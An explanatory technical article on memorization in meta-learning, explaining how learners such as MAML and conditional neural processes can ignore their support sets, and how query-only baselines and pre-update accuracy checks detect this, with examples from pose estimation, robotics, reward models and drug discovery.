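# Memorization versus adaptation in meta-learning: why a learner can ignore its task data, and how to detect and prevent it

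## How a meta-learner is trained, and two ways it can succeed

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many small problems so that it can solve a new one from a handful of examples. An ordinary neural network learns one function from one large dataset, as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the training examples. A meta-learner is usually also a neural network trained by gradient descent, but the goal is a procedure that turns a few labelled examples into good predictions on problems not seen during training. Researchers have applied such methods to recommendation, machine translation and control, where there may be little data for each new user or setting.

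A meta-learner can score almost perfectly in training without learning any such procedure. If its weights can store the answers to all the training problems, it can ignore the examples, and then it does poorly on new problems. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) named this failure the memorization problem. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), which treats each user of a language model as a separate problem to learn, calls memorization a central and well-known risk of the field and reports a new case of it.

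### Tasks, support sets and queries

A meta-learner is trained on many tasks, each a small learning problem such as telling five kinds of object apart or predicting which way one object is facing. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes meta-learning as treating entire tasks as training examples. Each example is therefore a small dataset with some questions about it, rather than a single picture and its label, as it would be for an ordinary network.

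That little dataset is the support set: the few labelled examples the learner can use to learn the task. The questions are the queries, further inputs from the same task whose labels the learner must predict. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, call a support set together with its queries an episode. In "5-way 1-shot" classification, for instance, the support set holds five labelled pictures, one from each of five classes, and a query is another picture from one of those classes. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review for a different audience, gives the support set and the queries the same roles.

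A meta-learner is meta-trained on one collection of tasks and meta-tested on tasks outside it. At meta-test, the learner still receives a support set for each new task, so it has data to learn from.

Two processes run at once during meta-training. The inner loop adapts the learner to one task, using that task's support set. The outer loop runs across tasks and changes the learner's weights so that the adaptation works better next time. With the notation of Yin and colleagues slightly simplified, the outer loop looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

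$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(x^*,\,y^*)\in \mathcal{D}_i^*} -\log q\left(y^* \mid x^*, \phi_i, \theta\right).$$

Each training task $i$, out of $N$, has a support set $\mathcal{D}_i$ and a set $\mathcal{D}_i^*$ of $K$ queries with their true labels. The symbol $\phi_i$ stands for whatever the learner works out from the support set, and $q$ is the probability it then gives to the right label $y^*$ for the query $x^*$. The loss is close to zero when $q$ is near 1 and becomes large as $q$ approaches 0.

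The support set enters this expression only through $\phi_i$, and no term rewards the learner for making $\phi_i$ useful. The sum depends on how good the answers to the queries are, regardless of where the information behind them came from. Rajendran and colleagues describe a meta-learner as a function that takes the support set and the query as inputs and outputs the predicted label. Such a function can ignore one input when the other is enough to get the training answers right.

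### One update of MAML

Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. It learns only a network's starting weights, without changing the network's design. From good starting weights, a few steps of plain gradient descent on the support set should solve a new task.

A single update begins with a batch of training tasks. For each task $i$, the algorithm measures the current network's error on the support set, written $\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{sup}}(\theta)$, and takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$:

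$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{sup}}(\theta).$$

This is the inner loop, and the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ play the part of $\phi_i$. Every task starts again from the same $\theta$ and ends with its own $\theta_i'$. The algorithm then measures how well each adapted network does on that task's queries, adds up the errors, and moves the shared starting weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{qry}}(\theta_i').$$

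The outer loop evaluates the error at the adapted weights but takes the gradient with respect to the starting weights, so it must differentiate through the inner step. The chain rule multiplies each task's query gradient by $I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{sup}}(\theta)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the second term contains the second derivatives of the support error. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient. It requires an extra backward pass through the network, and they also tried a version that needs less computation because it leaves out the second derivatives.

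Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and outputs $w$ whatever the input. There are two tasks, one where the answer is always 1 and one where it is always 3. The loss is squared error, the inner step size is 0.25, and the starting weight is $w = 0$. On the task with answer 1, the support gradient is $2(0-1) = -2$, so the inner step moves the weight to 0.5. On the task with answer 3, the gradient is $-6$ and the weight moves to 1.5. The query errors after adaptation are 0.25 and 2.25, a total of 2.5. Shifting the starting weight shifts each adapted weight by half as much (the factor is $1 - 0.25 \times 2$), so the outer gradient is $-2$ and the outer step raises the starting weight. With a sensible outer step size, the starting weight settles at $w = 2$. The unadapted model is then wrong on both tasks, but one inner step takes it halfway to either answer, and the total error after adaptation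 is 0.5.

So MAML needs starting weights that are a few gradient steps from being good at each task, even if they aren't good at any task themselves. Real systems take more than one inner step. The version that Yin and colleagues trained on images took five in training and twenty at test time.

### One prediction of a conditional neural process

Some meta-learners dispense with gradient steps at test time altogether. The conditional neural process (CNP), which Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, proposed, takes the support set as an input and produces its prediction in a forward pass. It works in three stages:

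1. **Encode.** A network $h$ takes one support example at a time, input and label together, and turns it into a list of numbers, $r_j = h(x_j, y_j)$.
2. **Average.** The CNP takes the mean of these lists, $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j$. The summary $r$ has the same length however many examples there are, and their order makes no difference to it.
3. **Decode.** A second network $g$ takes the summary together with the query, $g(x^*, r)$, and outputs a prediction. For a numerical label this is a mean and a variance, so the CNP also gives a measure of its own uncertainty.

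In Garnelo and colleagues' first experiment, the tasks were random curves, with a few points on a curve as the support set and other positions along it as the queries. The encoder had three layers and produced 128 numbers for each point, and the decoder had five layers. Training repeatedly drew a curve, picked some of its points as the support set, and adjusted both networks by gradient descent to raise the probability of the true values. All of the learning took place in this outer loop, while the inner loop only encoded the support points and averaged the results.

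Another of their experiments shows what the weights and the support set each contribute. They trained a CNP to complete pictures of handwritten digits from a support set of a few known pixels. Given a single uninformative pixel, black and at the edge of the picture, it produced the average of all the digits in the dataset, which came from the weights. With more known pixels, the output moved from the average towards the particular digit.

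Averaging produces a single summary vector, which can become a bottleneck when the function behind the data has rich spatial structure, as *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (2026) points out. That paper applies relatives of the CNP to sharpening coarse weather data. Variants that use attention build a separate summary for each query, which takes more computation.

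A learner of this type is called "amortised". *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains amortisation as spreading the computation needed for adaptation over the training phase, so that a quick forward pass can replace a long calculation at test time. In the random-curves example, a Gaussian process, the standard statistical tool for such curves, needs a fresh calculation for every new set of points, and the work grows with the cube of the number of points. The CNP's work grows only in proportion to that number, because the rest was done during training. The drawback is that the CNP doesn't tailor its calculation to each support set. In the closely related latent neural process, one learned map has to serve every possible support set, and *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) lists the resulting error, the amortisation gap, as a separate drawback.

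*Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) uses the word more broadly, arguing that all meta-learning relies on amortisation of some kind. MAML fits this broader sense because its starting weights carry the results of earlier training into each new task. In the narrower and more useful sense, an amortised learner is one that adapts in its forward pass, which includes CNPs and transformers that learn from examples in their input.

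### Two solutions to the pose task

Yin and colleagues built a set of tasks on which both MAML and the CNP can fail. They took 65 3D models from the Pascal 3D dataset, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, sofas and television monitors. They randomly chose 50 for meta-training and kept the other 15 for meta-testing. For each object they rendered 100 grey-scale images, 128 by 128 pixels, with the object lying on a table at a random rotation. Each object is one task, and an episode contains 30 of its images with their labels, half in the support set and half as queries.

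The label is the object's angle of rotation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The angle is measured from a canonical pose that counts as unrotated, and each object has its own. No image is marked with this pose, so a picture of an unfamiliar object does not reveal how far the object has turned from it.

The labels in the support set do reveal it. Suppose one support image of a chair is labeled 40 degrees, and the query shows the same chair turned 25 degrees further in the same direction. The answer is then 65 degrees. A learner that can judge the rotation between two views of an object can solve the task this way, even for an object that was not in its training data. Weights that work this way are called an adaptation solution.

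The network can also get 65 with a memorization solution. It recognises the chair as one of its fifty training objects, has that chair's canonical pose stored in its weights, and reads the angle off the query image without using the support set. Finn's lecture slides, *The Peculiar Optimization and Regularization Challenges in Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, explain that the network can either store the canonical poses in its weights and ignore the support data, or store nothing about the poses and learn them from the support data, and that both solutions lower the training error.

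Storing the poses takes little capacity. Specifying an angle to one part in a hundred, or 3.6 degrees, takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so fifty of them take about 330 bits, or 42 bytes. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so anything retained must be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a hundred parameters would hold all fifty poses. The smallest model they measured had about 80,000 parameters and stored some 339,000 bits, a thousand times what the poses require. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a much lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter, at which some 400 parameters would still hold the poses.

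These rates come from transformers and may not apply to a convolutional image network. The 330 bits also cover only the stored angles. A memorizing network must also learn to distinguish fifty objects from any viewpoint, which is harder. But small image networks routinely learn tasks like this, so limited capacity will not prevent memorization.

The toy version of MAML shows why training may even favour the stored answers. If the input now names the task and the model has a separate weight for each name, it can set one weight to 1 and the other to 3 and be right on both tasks before it adapts. The support error and its gradient are then zero, so the inner step leaves the weights unchanged. The total query error is also zero, which beats the 0.5 that the best shared starting weight could achieve. In the pose task, the image of the object identifies the task. Yin and colleagues describe the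 same outcome for full-size MAML, where training can converge to weights that solve every training task and barely move during adaptation. In a CNP, the decoder learns to use only the query, so the summary has no effect on the output.

The stored poses are useless for a new object. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the image doesn't show where the zero lies, the best policy is to always answer 5, which gives a mean squared error of $100/12$, or about 8.3. The plain CNP of Yin and colleagues did about the same, scoring 8.48 on the fifteen test objects. A memorizing MAML is slightly better off because its gradient steps still run at meta-test and can in principle adapt the weights to the new object. But it starts from a poor initialization, since training did not prepare its weights to adapt.

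The failure is this complete only when the canonical poses of different objects are unrelated. If the test sofas shared a zero direction with the training sofas, a learner could recover part of the answer from the image alone. Many practical problems are of this milder kind, where the failure is easier to miss than a score at chance level. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that recommends prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history, with each patient as a task. A system that had memorized its training patients would still do passably on new ones, because symptoms help predict treatment for any patient. But it would do no better than an ordinary model trained on all the patients' pooled records, and it would make no use of the medical history.

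### How memorization differs from other overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a network fits its particular training examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. On the pose task, it would store the label of each of the 5,000 training images separately, which would take about 33,000 bits, and it would fail on a new view of a familiar chair. A memorizing meta-learner handles the new view because it has learned how each training object's appearance changes as the object turns, and this holds for views it has not seen. Finn's slides call the first problem memorizing datapoints and the second memorizing functions. A blog post that shares its title with the original paper, *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020), compares the learner to a student who has seen every type of problem so often that they can do the homework without going to class. The student can solve new problems of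 the familiar types but gets stuck on a new type.

Tests of such a system therefore have to hold out whole objects. An engineer who instead tests the learner on a held-out fifth of each training object's images will see excellent results even if the learner cannot adapt at all.

Poor results on held-out objects do not prove memorization either, because they can also come from learner overfitting. Rajendran and colleagues describe this as a separate failure, in which the learner uses its support sets on the training tasks, but in a way that does not carry over to new ones. On the pose task, the network might compare support and query images using features that only the fifty training objects have. It might also use the support set only to identify which training object is present (task identification), and then rely on a stored pose. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*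 (2020) distinguishes memorization from learner overfitting by whether the support set contributes to the adaptation, which it does only in learner overfitting.

The difference affects which remedy to choose. Learner overfitting is ordinary overfitting caused by too few tasks instead of too few examples, and it can occur even when no single function could answer every training task. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) argues that task-level versions of the usual regularisers ease it. The same paper treats memorization as specific to training with an inner and an outer loop, because it arises when the shared weights can predict the query labels without the inner loop. Rajendran and colleagues trace memorization to the fact that a single function of the query can solve all the training tasks.

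## Checking whether the tasks let the learner ignore its data

Memorization can happen only when the training tasks allow it, and a designer can check for this before training. The tasks allow it if someone who saw only the query, and no support set, could give the right label on every training task. The pose task allows it, because anyone who had learned the fifty canonical poses could label the queries this way.

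### Mutually exclusive tasks

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function of the query can solve them all. Rajendran and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. In one, the learner must output 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in the other the labels are swapped. A photograph of a dog therefore needs a different answer in each task. The learner can't tell from the photograph which task it came from, but it can tell from one labelled dog in the support set. A network that ignores the support set can only guess, so its training loss stays high.

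If dogs are instead 0 and cats are 1 in every task, an ordinary classifier can solve them all. It still can if we add a task with different animals, such as horses as 0 and cows as 1, because each picture still has only one correct label and one network can learn all four animals. That network will fail on sheep and goats because its training didn't determine which is 0 and which is 1.

Yin and colleagues built tasks like these from Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. They gave each of 1,200 training characters a permanent label from 1 to 20, instead of reassigning labels for each task as is usual, and made every task by drawing one character for each label. With one example per character, MAML classified new characters correctly 7.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Tasks that fail the check don't always lead to such poor results. In an easier five-way version with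 fixed labels, Rajendran and colleagues' MAML models still reached 98% accuracy on new characters.

The definition of mutually exclusive tasks is all-or-nothing, which limits its use. If one task in a hundred swaps the label numbers of dogs and cats, the tasks are mutually exclusive, yet a classifier that ignores its support sets can still be right in the other ninety-nine. A designer needs to measure how much the query alone reveals about its label.

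### How much the query leaves open

One such measure is the conditional entropy $H(y^*\mid x^*)$, the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label after seeing the query. When the two numberings of dogs and cats are equally common, it is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. It falls to about 0.08 bits when only one task in a hundred swaps the numbering, and to 0 when the numbering never changes.

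Conditional mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the support set $\mathcal{D}$ removes:

$$I(y^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*) = H(y^*\mid x^*) - H(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D}).$$

When the two numberings are equally common, the support set removes the full bit of uncertainty about the label. It can never remove more uncertainty than remains once the query is known, so it adds no information about the label on tasks where the query alone determines it.

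Yin and colleagues apply the same measure to the model's prediction $\hat{y}^*$ in place of the true label. They define complete memorization as

$$I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta)=0.$$

Under this definition, changing the support set does not change the prediction for fixed weights and a fixed query. A network that gives the same answer to every query also meets the definition, even though it has memorized nothing. The definition therefore identifies a memorization solution only when the model also does well on its training tasks.

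Ignoring the support set does no harm if queries from new tasks also give away their labels. Yin and colleagues place the harm where

$$I(y^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*) \gg I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta),$$

that is, where the support set carries much more information about the true label than the model's prediction takes from it. The left-hand side refers to the whole population of tasks, including those the learner has yet to meet. In the pose task, the image settles the angle for the fifty training objects, but for a new object it leaves the whole 6.6 bits of the angle open. A good support set supplies nearly all of them, and a memorizing model takes none.

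So the designer has to check whether the query alone is enough to determine the label, both in the training tasks and in the tasks the system will face in use. The dangerous case is when the query is enough in training but not in use.

### Why a low training loss fits both solutions

Because the meta-training loss is a negative log-probability, the lowest average loss a learner can reach is $H(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})$ if it uses both the query and the support set, and $H(y^*\mid x^*)$ if it uses only the query. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information on the training tasks.

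*APT* (2026) puts a limit on this gap for robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If the image leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{both}}+\varepsilon,$$

where the two losses are the best that a policy can achieve with both inputs and with the image alone. The argument carries over to meta-learning if the identity of the task takes the place of the instruction. A support set helps by showing which task the query belongs to. If the query already leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of uncertainty about that, the support set can lower the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. A picture of a familiar chair leaves almost none.

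The inequality compares the best possible losses but doesn't determine which solution a given run will reach. *APT* argues that gradient descent tends towards the image-only policy because it is simpler. This argument is weaker for meta-learning, where Yin and colleagues regard the memorization solution as more complex because its weights must hold the answers to every task. In their pose experiments, however, the runs that memorized ended with lower training error than the runs that adapted, so choosing the run with the lowest training loss would have selected one that memorized.

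### Common leaks

Any feature of the query that reveals its task can let the learner ignore the support set. These are the usual ones:

- Class labels that stay the same from task to task. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, fixed the labels on purpose in order to produce memorization and study it.
- A task identifier in the input, such as a customer number or a hospital code. Yin and colleagues' toy problem of fitting sine waves has this leak, because the input includes the wave's amplitude.
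- A background that goes with one task. Robot datasets often come from an operator who repeats one job in one scene, so that, as Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out, a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet".
- Recording conditions that vary with the task. In an experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), each robot task had its own camera viewpoint. Going from two viewpoints to ten in this way cut the policy's success outside its training distribution to zero.
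- A recognisable person, whether from a face, a voice, a writing style or an unusual combination of age and complaints.

More varied data helps only if the same variation appears across tasks, so the common instinct to collect more of it can fail, as the viewpoint result shows. When each task has its own viewpoints, adding more of them gives the learner more ways to identify the task without using its task data.

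A large dataset can contain very few tasks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a robot demonstration of $T$ frames supplies $T$ pairs of image and action but only one instruction. Thousands of frames may therefore cover only a handful of scenes, each with a single instruction to remember.

In several of these robot cases, the model ignores a written instruction. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, ran into the same problem with a true support set, one or more demonstrations of a new task that the robot must then perform in a different arrangement of objects. They trained on data from DROID, a public collection of 76,000 demonstrations. Many DROID scenes permit only one task, for example because they contain a single object, so a model can act on the current camera image and ignore the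 demonstrations. Fu and colleagues also recorded 1,098 demonstrations in scenes that each allowed more than two tasks.

### A baseline that sees only the query

One test is to train an ordinary network on the pooled queries, with no support sets, and compare it with the meta-learner on the training tasks. If the ordinary network does as well, the labels can be predicted from the queries alone and memorization is possible. This test is more reliable than reading through the data, which will not reveal every leak because a network may pick up on a shadow or a camera artefact that no designer would think of.

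The two learners need the same data for the comparison to be fair. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) shows one way to do this. Its experiment had ten tasks with 1,000 episodes each, and the ordinary networks trained on all the support and query sets combined. The labels have to stay as they were in the episodes. If the meta-learner sees dogs numbered 0 in one episode and 1 in the next, the baseline must too, because making the numbering consistent would leak label information that the meta-learner never had. The test images should be new images from the training tasks, since the memorization solution also works on new views of familiar objects.

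Lian and colleagues ran a test of this type on a robot policy built on a vision-language model with four billion parameters. They trained it with the instructions masked and compared its success rates on two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa and LIBERO, with those of a policy that received the instructions.

| Test set | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
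| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene goes with one task, so the instructions hardly matter. In the Goal set, several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, use the same bowls, stove and drawer, and the policy's performance collapses without instructions. The scenes here play the same role as the photographs in the cat and dog example.

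In another experiment, Lian and colleagues trained an image-only policy on two large collections of real robot recordings. Its training loss fell to 0.13, against 0.08 for the full policy, but it almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different from the recordings. They take this as the key evidence that policies learn a visual shortcut. But an ordinary policy from the same software framework, trained with instructions, succeeded 55.2% of the time in that simulator, so it can't have settled on the same solution as the image-only one. A strong query-only baseline proves that the shortcut exists, but finding out whether a particular learner took it requires testing that learner.

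### What the baseline can miss

A poor score is weaker evidence than a good one. The baseline may fail because it is too small or training stopped too early, while a larger meta-learner would have had room to store the answers. The baseline should therefore be at least as large as the meta-learner, start from the same pretrained weights if there are any, and train for as long. The result on LIBERO Goal is convincing partly because the same kind of network did well on the other sets.

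Partial leaks are harder to deal with. Pan and colleagues describe memorization as a spectrum, where learners vary in how much they rely on the support set versus what they have stored. A baseline that does worse than the meta-learner but much better than chance suggests the middle of that spectrum, where a learner can get most of the training reward without the support set.

Personalised language models offer a simple case. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two replies a person will prefer, and it can treat each user as a task, with the user's past choices as the support set. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) imagines one user who prefers a formal reply to a given prompt and another who prefers a casual one. A model that doesn't know the user averages the two and satisfies neither. *Capturing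 Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) expresses the loss as an inequality. If $z$ is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers the first reply, then

$$\mathbb{E}\max(z,\,1-z)\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}z,\,1-\mathbb{E}z).$$

The left side is the best success rate for a model that learns who the user is before choosing, and the right side is the best rate for one that must choose without that information. If users with firm preferences split evenly, the rates are 100% and 50%. If four in five want the formal reply, the rates are 100% and 80%, and the incentive to use the support set is much weaker. Over a whole dataset in which people mostly agree, the difference may be a few percentage points.

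Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a personalised reward model that had stopped using its users' choices. The model condenses each user's choices into a summary, much as a CNP does. On data with two or four types of user, who valued qualities such as helpfulness or honesty, the summaries for all types merged into one cluster. Kim and Kim explain that noisy feedback makes the summaries hard to learn, and that the prompt and replies already contain enough information for the network to predict the choices.

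The second reason is a leak, but it can't fully explain why the learner ignored the summaries. In a simpler dataset about pets, all users answered the same prompt but differed in their tastes, so the prompt alone could not determine a user's choice. A version built on a language model with eight billion parameters still ignored the summaries, while one with three billion did not. A learner can evidently ignore its support set even when the tasks require it. Doing so lowers training accuracy, which makes it easier to notice than memorization.

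Running the query-only baseline on new tasks also shows how much the meta-learner gains from the support sets. In drug discovery, for example, each task is an assay, a laboratory test of many molecules against one biological target, and the support set is a few molecules with known results. The same molecule may be active in one assay and inactive in another, so the query molecule alone only partly predicts its label. Schimunek, Seidl and colleagues (2023), in *Context-enriched molecule representations improve few-shot drug discovery*, introduced a baseline called Frequent Hitters, which ignores the support set and so has to learn each molecule's average activity across assays. On 157 new assays from the FS-Mol benchmark, it improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.182 over a random classifier. MAML, with 16 support molecules per assay, improved it by 0.159, and the best method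 by 0.241.

The results behind those averages differ between enzyme families. Of the 157 assays, 125 concerned kinases, a family whose active regions are very alike, so a molecule that blocks one may well block others. On these, Frequent Hitters scored 0.207, and a plain search for molecules similar to those in the support set scored 0.109. On the 20 assays for another family, the hydrolases, the similarity search did better, scoring 0.166 against 0.098 for Frequent Hitters. A learner can predict much of the answer from the molecule alone for kinases but little for hydrolases, and a single score for the benchmark mostly reflects the kinases.

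*Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning under Assay Heterogeneity* (Kmicikiewicz, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with numerical activities and between 4 and 32 support molecules. Frequent Hitters beat MAML at every support size. It beat the CNP with up to 16 molecules and was about level with it at 32.

The CNP was using its support sets, but it used them badly when they held only a few molecules, which can look like memorization. A learner that ignored its support sets should do about as well as the pooled baseline, and extra support molecules should hardly affect it. The CNP's score (the share of variance it explained) rose from −0.176 with four molecules to 0.120 with 32, while the baseline's went from 0.086 to 0.131. Kmicikiewicz and colleagues blame the variety of the training assays, which leaves the learner with too vague an idea of what a new assay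 will be like. Losing to a query-only baseline on new tasks means that the learner gets no net benefit from its support sets, and memorization is only one possible cause.

### When the labels have a meaning

Yin and colleagues imagine a prescription system with a leak that its designer cannot easily fix. The support set is the patient's record of earlier prescriptions and how well they worked, the query is the patient's current symptoms, and the label is the drug to prescribe.

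Suppose a standard drug suits 90% of patients with an infection, and the other 10% are allergic to it and need a different one. The symptoms alone leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the right drug, and the medical history removes that uncertainty by recording the allergy. If the query contains only the symptoms, the tasks are mutually exclusive, because two patients with identical symptoms may need different drugs. A network that ignored the histories would be wrong on a tenth of its training cases, so the loss would push it towards using them.

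Real queries also include details such as a patient's age, weight and mix of complaints, which together may be enough to identify each person in the training data. The network can then memorize who is allergic and reach 100% training accuracy without using the histories. For new patients it defaults to the standard drug, which is right for 90% of them and wrong for everyone with the allergy. Using the patients' histories would have prevented all of these errors, but the drop from 100% to 90% looks like ordinary overfitting.

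When the classes are cats and dogs, the designer can renumber them at random for each task because the numbers are arbitrary. Yin and colleagues point out that prescriptions can't be assigned to symptoms at random, because the two are closely related. If the training data swapped the names of two drugs from patient to patient, the model could not learn which drug treats which illness, and would have to work this out again from each new patient's short record. Deleting the details that identify a patient is only a partial solution, since some of them, such as age and weight, also affect which treatment is right.

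The query-only baseline still works here, provided the designer tests it both on new visits by the training patients and on patients it has never seen. In this example, it would score 100% on the first test and 90% on the second, and the ten-point difference comes from stored patient identities. Among the new patients, it would score 0% on those with the allergy and 100% on those without it.

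## Measuring whether a trained learner uses its data

Once a query-only baseline has exposed a shortcut in the training tasks, an engineer has to test whether the trained learner uses it. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that test performance alone often gives an incomplete picture of how well a learner adapts. A poor score on new tasks can come from memorization, learner overfitting or too little training. An engineer can distinguish these causes by withholding or changing the support set and measuring how much the learner's answers change.

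### Accuracy before and after adaptation

MAML can make predictions with its starting weights before the inner loop runs, so its accuracy can be compared before and after adaptation. Pre-update accuracy is the share of queries it predicts correctly with the starting weights, and post-update accuracy is the share it predicts correctly after its gradient steps on the support set. The test measures both on the training tasks, then post-update accuracy on new tasks.

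This adds only one forward pass per task to a normal training run. As with the query-only baseline, the training-task queries should be images that the learner has not trained on. For numerical labels, error replaces accuracy, and the reference point is the error of a constant guess, about 8.3 in the pose task.

| Pre-update, training tasks | Post-update, training tasks | Post-update, new tasks | Likely explanation |
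|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Memorization |
| Near chance | High | Low | Learner overfitting |
| Near chance | High | High | Adaptation |
| High | High | High | The query may settle the answer on new tasks too |
| Near chance | Low | Low | Too little training, or too strong a penalty on the weights |

When all three numbers are high, the engineer should also measure pre-update accuracy on the new tasks. If that is high too, the learner can answer new queries without any support set, and there may be nothing to fix. If it is near chance, the learner's accuracy on new tasks comes from the gradient steps, even though the training tasks didn't require them.

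Rajendran and colleagues plotted these numbers while training MAML with fixed labels on MiniImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs. In one run, pre-update accuracy was high on the training tasks but accuracy on held-out tasks stayed poor, which points to memorization. Another run, which differed only in its random seed, also did poorly on held-out tasks but had a wide gap between pre-update and post-update accuracy, so its problem was learner overfitting. Held-out accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two runs.

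### Fixed labels on Omniglot and MiniImagenet

Yin and colleagues measured pre-update accuracy in their fixed-label Omniglot experiment and in a similar one on MiniImagenet. MiniImagenet has 100 classes of photographs, with 64 used for training, 12 for tuning and 24 for testing. They divided the 64 training classes among five labels, four with 13 classes each and one with 12.

Drawing one class per label gives about 343,000 different MiniImagenet tasks, but one ordinary classifier can still solve them all.

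Yin and colleagues trained plain MAML on these tasks, along with a version regularized by a penalty on the information its unadapted weights can store.

| Tasks | Guessing | MAML: pre-update, training tasks | MAML: new tasks | Regularized: pre-update, training tasks | Regularized: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 5% | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 5% | 45.1% | 50.7% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
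| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 20% | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 20% | 21.0% | 41.6% | 20.2% | 53.8% |

Plain MAML and the regularized version both came close to 100% accuracy on the training tasks after adaptation, so accuracy there did not distinguish them. Their accuracy before adaptation differed sharply in the 1-shot experiments. On Omniglot, plain MAML was already right 99.2% of the time before it saw the support set, so adaptation could add at most 0.8 points. The regularized version started at chance and gained about 95 points from adaptation. On new characters, plain MAML barely beat guessing, while the regularized version was right five times out of six.

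The 45.1% for 5-shot Omniglot is an average across runs with a standard deviation of 38.9 points, so individual runs must have ended far apart, and the average may not describe any of them. Accuracy on new characters also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points. A middling average like this is a reason to look at each run separately.

On MiniImagenet, the size of the gains also depends on the baseline used for comparison. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which gives each query the label of the most similar support image, scored 41.1% in the 1-shot test and 51.0% in the 5-shot test. Plain MAML did much worse, which is strong evidence that something had gone wrong. The regularized version beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by less than three percentage points in both tests, so reducing pre-update accuracy to chance did not guarantee a large advantage on hard images.

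### Where pre-update accuracy misleads

In the 5-shot MiniImagenet experiment, pre-update accuracy didn't reveal that plain MAML would do worse on new classes. Plain MAML started at 21.0% and the regularized version at 20.2%, both practically at chance, yet plain MAML finished 12 points lower. Low pre-update accuracy shows that the starting weights don't produce the answers on their own, but not that the gradient steps extract anything useful from the support set.

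Learner overfitting is one possible explanation. Another is that the starting weights already store the answers, but the network gives them only after gradient steps. Suppose the weights hold the right label for every training class, but a large constant added to the output for label 1 makes the network always answer 1, so its accuracy before any update is 20%. A gradient step on almost any support set will shrink that constant, because label 1 is wrong for four out of five support pictures, and the network will then give the stored answers.

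To separate these explanations, the engineer can also adapt the network to the support set of a different training task that shares no classes with the original, then test it on the original queries. If the network still classifies them correctly, the answers came from its weights. If a learner compares the query with the support pictures, its accuracy should drop towards chance, because none of those pictures shows the query's class.

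Training a network to have a low pre-update score does not solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues also tested TAML, a version of MAML that encourages the unadapted network to spread its probability evenly over the labels. On 5-shot Omniglot, its pre-update accuracy averaged 6.7%, close to the ideal 5%, but it reached only 67.9% on new characters, against 94.1% for the regularized version. On 1-shot MiniImagenet, its pre-update accuracy was 99.4%, the same as plain MAML's. A network can score this high while spreading its probability almost evenly, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. If it gives the right label 21% and the other four slightly less, it can still score 100%. Recording the pre-update loss as well as the accuracy would reveal these near-even predictions.

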